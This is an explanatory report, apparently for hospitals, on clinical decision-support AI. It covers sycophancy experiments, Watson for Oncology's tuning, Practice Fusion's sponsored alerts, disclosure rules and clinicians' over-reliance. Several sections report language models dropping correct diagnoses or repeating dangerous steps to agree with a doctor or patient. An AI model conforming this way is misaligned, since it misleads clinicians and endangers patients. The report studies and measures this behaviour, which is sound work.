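| Correct leaning | 69 | 18 | 87 |
| Wrong leaning | 54 | 2 | 56 |

The doctor's suggestion, when correct, fixed 18 of the 30 wrong answers (60%), compared with 3 that changed by chance. When incorrect, it made 16 of the 70 correct answers wrong (23%), again compared with 3 by chance. Staff should also record which diagnosis replaced each correct answer. If 14 changed to the doctor's suggestion and 2 to some other diagnosis, all 16 are errors, but only the 14 count as agreement. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tested the effect of patients' beliefs, models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7%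 of conversations, and nearly half of those changes were to a diagnosis the patient hadn't proposed.

The effect on patients depends on how often the doctors are right. Suppose they lean towards the correct diagnosis in 80 of every 100 cases.

| Per 100 patients | Assistant not told the leaning | Assistant told the leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant correct overall | 70 | 81 |
| Doctor wrong, assistant correct | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
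| Doctor right, assistant wrong | 24 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

Sharing the leaning makes the assistant more accurate overall and spares the doctors about 14 mistaken objections. It also loses about 3 of the 14 cases in which the assistant would have caught a doctor's error. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss this loss. (The arithmetic assumes that the assistant does equally well on the cases doctors get wrong. Those cases are probably harder for it too, so it would catch fewer errors in practice.)

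These estimates are rough because they come from only a hundred cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 34% for the spoiled answers and from 42% to 75% for the corrected ones. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on simulated consultations with GPT-4.1 in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. Accuracy rose from 50% to between 56% and 60% after a correct suggestion and fell to 48% after a wrong one. The fall would amount to one patient if the comparison used 50 cases.

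How the clinician expresses her leaning also matters. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one (46%) than when she only asserted it (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often when she gave reasons (43%) than when she didn't (74%). A hospital should therefore test both forms, then repeat the whole test with typical custom instructions and stored memory switched on to see what the tuning adds.

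### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction. When Chen, Gao and colleagues told the models they could reject a request, GPT-4o's rejections rose from none to 31 of 50. Also prompting it to recall the facts about the drugs raised them to 47. The researchers point out that this doesn't scale, because someone must know in advance which fact the user has got wrong.

Lopez and colleagues had more success with a general statement, "I am not confident in my reasoning", placed before the clinician's input. With GPT-5, it recovered the correct diagnoses that misleading input had pushed off the list, and it kept the benefit of expert input. But it did little to return the correct diagnosis to the top of the list. Prompting of this kind also did not reliably stop the most dangerous suggestions. Across three models and three ways of signalling doubt, the share of potentially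 fatal steps that the models repeated fell only from 30% to 24%, and one of the three ways of signalling doubt increased the share for GPT-5. A hospital could add the statement to every question automatically, but a guess and a confident specialist opinion would then reach the assistant with the same expression of doubt.

A better defence against dangerous advice is to ask the same question many times and keep only the steps that appear in most answers. With 20 runs, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. However, it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested, and it requires generating 20 answers instead of one. More reasoning is another option, but in GPT-5 it came with the resistance to good arguments shown in the earlier table.

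Hospitals that can train a model have a stronger tool. Chen, Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 nonsensical drug requests. GPT-4o mini then rejected all 100 nonsensical requests about cancer drugs, which weren't in its training data, up from 12 before training. The models' scores on general medical exams barely changed. However, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B with only 12. The researchers consider this a good balance and note that the models explained their refusals. Doctors may disagree if one in four of their reasonable requests is refused, and they may stop using the model.

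Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to the memory system Mem0. The table shows averages over three runs on the science and medical questions, and accuracy on a separate test of remembering facts from long conversations.

| Memory system | Switched to the user's misconception | Facts recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that notes may be mistaken | 2.4% | 72.6% |
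| Assistant's replies also stored | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of whole conversations | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries look best, but the researchers had no way to update them and expect old and new claims to pile up and contradict each other. When the assistant's replies were stored, they were often mixed up with the user's beliefs. A hospital could avoid much of the difficulty by letting the assistant remember format, specialty and formulary but not opinions about diagnosis or treatment. The doctor would have to restate any relevant clinical preference, which is a small inconvenience but makes the preference visible.

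The most direct protection is to withhold the doctor's view from the model until it has answered. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" order for assistants that conform easily. It protects only the first answer, since Kim and colleagues found that later objections can still overturn it, so the software should keep that answer on screen after the doctor replies. The drawback is that the model's first answer can't draw on the doctor's expertise. In the NEJM cases, expert input raised the share of lists containing the true diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, although some of that gain came from models copying the diagnosis from the expert's list. The doctor also sees the assistant's answer before committing to her own, and may accept it when it is wrong.

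Even when the question leaves out the doctor's opinion, an assistant that reads the patient's record may find "probable pneumonia" in the admission note and an order for antibiotics, much as the billing models picked up doctors' suspicions from their charges. Software could rewrite the case before the model reasons about it. Zuo (2026) proposes a related design for patients' questions, with one component that handles the conversation and another that makes the diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested such rewriting on 1,000 cases retold in patients' own voices. Rewriting each case before diagnosis halved the accuracy gap caused by the patient's way of telling it and raised accuracy overall. Forcing the case into a fixed schema closed the same gap but lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. A hospital that removes doctors' opinions from a record should therefore check that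 the rewritten version still contains the findings behind those opinions.

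## Telling clinicians how the system has been tuned

A doctor can allow for a system's tuning only if she knows about it. If she knows that a treatment recommender learned from doctors in another country, she can check its advice against her own national guidelines. She has less reason to check if she thinks the advice sums up research from around the world, as some users of Watson for Oncology mistakenly thought.

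### Whose advice Watson gave

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Staff entered a patient's details, and the system listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended). In a 2017 investigation, the health news site STAT reported that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had taught the system which treatment to recommend for which kind of patient. The article also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

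In one training session, three of these doctors discussed bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The radiation oncologist pointed out that no randomised trial supported many of these choices, but the group still had to give each treatment a colour. Later sessions added real cases from the hospital. The system learned from those cases which treatments the doctors preferred, but not from how long the patients lived.

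Users could easily miss this, because Watson also searched the medical literature and displayed relevant studies beside each recommendation, even though the recommendation had not come from those studies. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked about a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes and got a recommendation for a taxane, a chemotherapy drug he normally used only when it had. The study on the screen was about patients whose cancer had spread, and Watson had no way to show him why it had recommended the drug.

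Publishing a fact about a system's training doesn't ensure that users know it. IBM celebrated the New York hospital's role in its press releases. Yet at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of thoracic oncology told patients that they were getting a "worldwide consultation", and the chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that the database showed how doctors around the world treat colon cancer and what had worked best. When STAT asked about bias, the head of IBM's health division replied that the sheer amount of data removed it. IBM later claimed that she had meant Watson in general.

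Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence a "very unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer should be able to draw on it. This is a good reason to share the advice and also to say whose it is, since a doctor can't judge whether someone's experience applies to her patients without knowing where it came from.

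### Agreement with local doctors

Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, tested Watson in 2017 on 31 virtual patients. About a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were fairly similar and a third were completely different. The hospital dropped the project. Its oncologists thought Watson put too much weight on American studies. They had more confidence in Nordic research, which can draw on cancer registries that cover whole populations.

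With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of exact matches runs from about 19% to 50%. The result also depends on whether near matches count, because including them would double the concordance.

IBM publicised higher figures from other hospitals, which Fierce Biotech reported.

| Hospital | Concordance with local doctors |
|---|---|
| Manipal, India | Lung 96%, rectal 93%, colon 81% |
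| Bumrungrad, Thailand | Lung 91%, breast 76%, average over four cancers 83% |
| Gachon, South Korea | Colon 73%, gastric 49% |

The Korean investigators said their figure for gastric cancer was low because Korean and American doctors use some different drugs. Andrew Norden, then a senior health officer at IBM, said the figure should not discourage anyone and that hospitals should customise the tool for each country.

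Independent evidence supports this defence. Other Korean researchers found that national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. Emani, Rui and colleagues, in *Physicians’ Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, describe Mexican doctors who departed from Watson's advice because of cost and because it didn't follow Mexican guidelines. In China, Watson recommended immunotherapy drugs regardless of whether the national regulator had approved them.

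But the defence also weakens IBM's good results. If Watson's recommendations can differ from Korean doctors' because of local custom rather than error, they can match Indian doctors' because of shared custom, so the match doesn't show that either is right.

### Why concordance measures neither accuracy nor benefit

Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best treatment and that doctors choose it for 80 of them. Here are three invented recommenders.

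| Recommender | Agrees with the doctors | Recommends the best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors | 100 | 80 |
| Agrees when the doctors are right and corrects them when they are wrong | 80 | 100 |
| Repeats all 20 of the doctors' mistakes and adds 20 of its own | 80 | 60 |

The best and the worst recommender have the same concordance, and the one that adds nothing has the highest.

Concordance does set limits on accuracy. If c is the concordance and d is the share of patients for whom doctors choose the best treatment, then the recommender's accuracy lies between

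max(0, c + d − 1) and 1 − |c − d|

If the doctors are right 80% of the time, a concordance of 96% means the system is right between 76% and 84% of the time, so it is about as good as they are. With a concordance of 49%, the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 29% to 69%. None of the hospitals knew how often their doctors were right, and they would have had to follow patients' outcomes to find out. Even Emani and colleagues, whose work IBM funded, accept that concordance studies do not measure accuracy.

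Advice helps a patient only if it changes her treatment for the better. Emani and colleagues cite an Indian study in which a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together, changed 136 of 1,000 decisions after seeing Watson's information. In 55% of those cases, the information was recent evidence about newer treatments. This result is more useful than a concordance figure because it shows that Watson influenced care, though it doesn't show whether the 136 patients did better. If researchers measure concordance by comparing Watson's advice with the board's final decisions, they may count Watson's influence as independent agreement.

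A hospital in the Mongolian capital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's advice almost every time, according to Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad hospital in Thailand and whose company was the Mongolian hospital's majority owner. Concordance there would have been close to 100% whatever the quality of the advice. The Mongolian doctors were using a version that Bumrungrad had modified. Bumrungrad's own oncologists had little use for it because they already knew the treatments they had added. A label that named only the New York hospital would have omitted Bumrungrad's changes.

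### Tuning for a company that pays

Watson's trainers recommended what they thought was best for patients, but Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made health-record software, let drug companies shape its alerts. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

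Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid company. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had advertised the alert to the opioid company as a good return on investment. The opioid company's marketing department supplied the money and helped design the alert.

Prosecutors also alleged 13 similar arrangements with drug companies. They said the companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for showing them and, in some cases, drafted their wording. Practice Fusion settled these claims without a court deciding whether it was liable. The alerts numbered more than 230 million between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. Doctors wrote many prescriptions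 after seeing sponsored alerts, but the Justice Department does not estimate how many they would have written anyway.

Tuning for a sponsor can be easier to detect in a hospital's overall prescribing than tuning for the user. A sponsored alert pushes every doctor towards the same product, so a hospital can look for a shift in overall prescribing and compare the alert with guidelines that no sponsor chose. A system that adapts to its users reinforces each doctor's existing habits. A doctor who prescribes opioids freely and a colleague who avoids them could both receive advice that matches their habits, and the hospital's average might hardly change.

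Personalised advice and sponsored alerts also need different remedies. A doctor who dislikes personalised advice can turn the personalisation off if the hospital has told her about it. But telling her that a drug company paid for a harmful alert doesn't make it safe. The criminal agreement therefore required Practice Fusion to have an independent organisation approve every sponsored alert before use.

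### What clinicians do when they are told

Clinicians who used Watson wanted to know how it scored and ranked treatments. Emani and colleagues expect that an explanation would make users more comfortable trusting it. In a survey they cite, 51 Chinese oncologists rated Watson 8.1 out of 10 for medical education but only 6.4 for decision support. This suggests the oncologists valued material they could read and judge for themselves more than Watson's recommendations.

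An explanation can also lower trust if it reveals implausible reasoning. Because Watson displayed the study, Kang noticed that it didn't fit his patient. Without the study, the recommendation for a taxane might have looked more convincing. His doubts were reasonable, so a hospital shouldn't count lower trust of this kind as a failure of disclosure. But his case and Copenhagen's decision to drop Watson are anecdotes, and neither compares clinicians who knew about the tuning with clinicians who didn't.

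The experiment on hidden predictions by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason for caution about short notices, because clinicians can understand a notice and still fail to allow for what it tells them. In the experiment, clinicians missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, although they had confirmed that they understood the system's message.

No published experiment seems to have measured how clinicians use advice after being told that it was tuned to their own habits or opinions, so what follows is an inference from arithmetic. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 80% of the time. One assistant hasn't seen her diagnosis, and another tends to agree with it.

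| | Assistant that hasn't seen her opinion | Assistant that tends to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when she is right | 75% | 90% |
| Agrees when she is wrong | 25% | 60% |
| Chance that she is right after it agrees | 92% | 86% |
| Chance that she is right after it disagrees | 57% | 50% |

The second assistant's agreement should reassure her less, but its disagreement should worry her slightly more, because it rarely objects when she is right. A notice that reads only "this assistant adapts to you" could lead her to discount both. A better notice would tell her that the assistant's agreement is weak evidence and that she should take its objections seriously.

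### Does disclosure make doctors reject good advice?

Some hospitals may fear that a doctor who learns about the tuning will ignore advice that would have helped her patients. In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations that differ from a doctor's own plan, 60 are better than her plan and 40 are worse. Each better one does as much good as each worse one does harm.

| | Better advice followed | Worse advice followed | Net gain |
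|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, and she follows half of the advice | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Disclosure, and she follows a quarter of it | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Disclosure, and she checks the advice most likely to be wrong | 27 | 6 | 21 |

The fear is justified in the second row, where the disclosure makes her suspicious of everything and halves the benefit. In the third row, she learns from the disclosure where to look. The result also depends on how good the system is. If only 40 of the 100 recommendations were better than her plan, following half would do net harm, and general suspicion would halve that harm.

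The objection therefore needs evidence that the system is usually better than the doctor when they disagree. Concordance studies can't provide this, because they report how often the two disagree, not which was right. A hospital could test the objection by randomly choosing which doctors see the disclosure, then measuring what share of the good advice and what share of the bad advice each group follows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of good advice followed, it would need about 390 good recommendations in each group, and more if each doctor contributes several.

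Disclosure probably does the least harm to doctors who can check the reasons for advice. The Indian tumour board could read the evidence about newer treatments for itself, and the strength of that evidence didn't depend on who had chosen Watson's colours. Doctors without specialist training, like those in Mongolia, can't check advice in the same way, and a general warning may frighten them away from good advice or have no effect. They need to know where the advice is a poor fit for their patients. For example, an oncologist in Taipei told STAT that his patients often receive lower doses than American patients to limit side effects, and a doctor could act on a note saying this.

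### What a disclosure should state

A useful disclosure covers what was tuned, on whose behaviour, when, what the system withholds as a result, and how to switch the tuning off. The Practice Fusion case shows that it should also cover who paid. The table gives possible wording for NYU's shingles reminder and for a recommender like Watson. Its details about payment, the monthly count and the switches are invented.

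| | Vaccine reminder | Cancer treatment recommender |
|---|---|---|
| What was tuned | Which scheduled visits show the reminder | Which treatments appear in green, orange or red |
| On whose behaviour | Past responses by you and your colleagues | Preferences of oncologists at one New York hospital, with additions by a hospital in Bangkok |
| When | Every day, using records since January 2017 | Date of the last training for this cancer, and the version number |
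| What it withholds | About half of all reminders, including 40 of yours last month | Local treatments that the trainers did not consider |
| How to switch it off | "Show all my reminders" | "Show national guidelines instead" |
| Who paid | The hospital | The hospital, through a fee for each patient |

The count of hidden reminders matters most for the doctor whose clinic used to have no vaccine, because she can notice the number 40 and turn the reminders back on. The version number matters because IBM regularly released new versions of Watson without publishing a version history, so hospitals could not easily tell whether an earlier study applied to theirs. (Clinicians also need a notice when a new version arrives.)

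Few doctors will read six lines during a consultation. The hospital could put one sentence beside the advice, such as "Ranks treatments by the preferences of oncologists in New York", and link it to the rest. That sentence should state the fact most likely to change what the doctor does. A drug's lack of approval or insurance coverage usually qualifies, but the number of patients in the training data seldom does.

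### US transparency rules

US rules required a version of this disclosure for less than two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", ONC's term for facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how well it performs and how its maker will monitor it. The software had to show users a plain-language description on the screen or link to one, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

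A new rule, HTI-5, ends these requirements on 28 December 2026. It removes every source-attribute requirement, both for predictive tools and for alerts based on published evidence, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have duties under their contracts with hospitals, applicable FDA rules and nondiscrimination laws.

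ONC's reasoning relies on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers had an interest in that finding because they paid to provide the information, but it is easy to believe. The blog Nonalgorithmic argues that the information's main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools themselves. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, but it is unclear whether that will bring new transparency requirements, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

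The old requirements would have caught only some of the problems in this area. Developers had to disclose who had funded a tool, which is what Practice Fusion's users most needed to know. But the Justice Department also alleged that Practice Fusion had misled its certifier about other features of its software, so the company might well not have disclosed the funding honestly. The requirements applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. They probably would not have covered a suppression model that a hospital built for itself, as NYU did.

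A hospital can still use its purchase contract to ask for the 31 facts, and ask again at each update. It should also ask whether the product adapts to individual users, and require the vendor to report any payment from a company whose products the advice could favour. The hospital already has the answers for any tuning it does itself, and can give them to its clinicians without waiting for a vendor or a regulator.

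## Measuring whether clinicians rely on the system too much

A hospital needs to know how often its doctors follow the system when it is wrong. Software can easily count how often they accept the system's advice, but that count also includes the times the advice was right.

### Two rates

A hospital should measure separately how often clinicians follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If the system is right in a share p of cases, and clinicians follow a share a of its right advice and a share b of its wrong advice, then

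overall acceptance = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Very different values of a and b can give the same total. In the two invented wards below, the system is right in 85 of every 100 cases.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 77 of 85 (91%) | 68 of 85 (80%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 3 of 15 (20%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Overall acceptance | 80% | 80% |

Staff on ward A usually notice when the advice is wrong, while staff on ward B accept wrong advice as readily as right advice. A monthly report of acceptance rates would show no difference between the wards.

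Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations in 21 written cases. The researchers had made the recommendations wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted 66% of all recommendations, including 84% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

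They also rated how far they trusted each recommendation. Wrong ones scored about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so participants had some sense that something was amiss, but they still accepted half of them. A hospital therefore can't replace the two rates with a survey of trust. (The acceptance figures may be slightly low, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.)

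### Accepted errors when the system gets worse

The number of errors that reach patients depends on both the system and the clinicians. Suppose clinicians accept 60% of wrong advice and 80% of right advice, and the system's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% because clinical practice has changed. If those acceptance rates stay the same, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and accepted doubles from 9% to 18%.

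| Per 100 cases | System right in 85% | System right in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 9 | 18 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 68 | 56 |
| Overall acceptance | 77% | 74% |

Accepted errors double, although clinicians have not changed their behaviour. Overall acceptance falls by three points, which a manager could easily take to mean that clinicians have become more careful. To keep accepted errors at 9, clinicians would have to cut the share of wrong advice they accept from 60% to 30%, without being told that the system had got worse.

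The same arithmetic can make a very accurate system look safer than it is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists were misled by 10% of its errors. If they used a system that was wrong in 20% of cases and were still misled by 10% of its errors, the overall rate would be 2%.

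### Experiments with wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy.

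| | Radiologists (138) | Internal and emergency medicine (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 42% |
| Gave the right diagnosis both times | 28% | 17% |

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors in the top row susceptible and conclude that individuals vary widely. But two cases are too few to tell a susceptible doctor from an unlucky one. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each case, 25% would have been wrong twice and 25% not at all, which is close to what happened. A hospital shouldn't use a handful of test cases to decide which of its doctors need retraining. The study also had no cases without advice, so we can't tell whether some of these doctors would have misread the X-rays anyway.

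An experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

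Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group got the original advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the reasoning at 85% with the original advice and 73% with the altered advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases would have been about 28 points if the others were unaffected. (The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, so the results seem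 to leave out six.)

Both groups had the assistant, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than unaltered advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested two cues meant to help doctors spot the errors. In it, 72 doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which cue helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial, because a planted error could be easier for other models to detect than a mistake they would make themselves.

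### Doctors who don't follow good advice

Doctors also often disregard what a computer tells them. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether the skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. The dermatologists recorded an answer for each image, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was wrong on five images.

If researchers record the clinician's first answer, they can calculate the two rates more strictly by counting only the cases in which following or ignoring the advice could change the result. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 written questions each, with answers and citations from a language-model assistant.

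| | Doctor wrong, advice right: she followed it | Doctor right, advice wrong: she followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

The dermatologists in the image study passed up 1,245 corrections and were misled 82 times, so under-use cost them about 15 times as many right answers as over-reliance did. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, although the AI was right on 79% of the images and the researchers had told them that it was about 80% accurate. They could tell right advice from wrong, but only slightly: on average, they moved their answers a little further towards right advice. Most of their resistance to wrong advice therefore probably came from a general reluctance to change an answer. (The table seems to show the reverse, with wrong advice followed more often,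 but the scoring may explain that. Answers were positions on a scale, and the uncertain middle counted as wrong, so a doctor could lose a right answer by moving to the middle but could gain one only by moving beyond it.)

A rise in average accuracy can hide cases where clinicians rely on the system too much. In the language-model study, accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but when doctors thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been more plausible. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may also have read its citations more generously.

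Displaying reasons has also had mixed results in other studies. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. These features improved understanding or accuracy in 38 of the 53, but in 22, some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance.

Under-use also appeared in an early trial of a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have dismissed its good answers or not known how to ask for them.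 But in a 2026 randomised trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion.

### Decisions that are neither acceptance nor rejection

Counting how often doctors accept advice is a poor measure of reliance when they can adopt only part of it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult sepsis patients. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The AI had done better on past patients overall than the clinicians who originally treated them, but not on complex cases like these. Each physician saw advice in one of three forms and treated one randomly chosen patient without it.

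| Form of advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest (P = 0.077), and it was significantly better than the list of options to avoid.

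Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 27% of decisions. Unaided physicians chose it in 8%, so some apparent acceptance is coincidence. The increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations, which suggests some over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, physicians also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think the advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case. A hospital that counted only exact matches would record these decisions as rejections and miss most of the benefit.

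### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a system for years might lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which software can mark possible polyps (growths that sometimes become cancer) on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results of a 2025 Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. They found an adenoma, a common type of polyp, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

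*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
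| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after the AI period differed significantly from those before it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced endoscopists were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

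The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary, but it would still matter to a hospital whose software fails for an afternoon, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have depended on it.

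Other evidence suggests that clinicians don't lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, though growing experience could have masked a loss of skill in this study too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. They compared only six people, so the difference may come from who was in each group.

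Some hospital leaders doubt that a loss of skill would matter for long. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth, who once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they rarely need to. The comparison holds for skills that a tool has made unnecessary, but it is weaker for diagnosis with decision support, because doctors still need the skill that the system might be eroding to judge whether its advice is wrong.

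### How tuning could raise over-reliance

A doctor has little reason to check advice that usually matches her own view. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of disclosure, an assistant that hasn't seen the doctor's diagnosis would disagree with her in 35 of 100 cases, while one that tends to agree with her diagnosis would disagree in 16. If disagreement is what makes her look again, she would do so less than half as often with the second assistant.

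Some indirect evidence supports this mechanism. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and radiologists then followed many wrong ones. But every radiologist saw those ten, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Tuning that raises trust without improving accuracy should therefore lead clinicians to follow more of both kinds of advice.

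Tuning can also do harm that the stricter rates don't capture, because they leave out cases in which the doctor and the system are both wrong from the start. A system that agrees with its user (sycophancy, in a language model) produces errors of this kind. If the doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, the independent assistant shares 5 of her errors and the agreeable one shares 12. With the agreeable one, she has 7 fewer chances to correct herself, even if she always resists wrong advice. Even with an AI that nobody had tuned to them, the dermatologists and the AI were both wrong at first in 546 cases, and the final answer was right in only 3. A hospital that tunes a system to its users should count shared errors separately.

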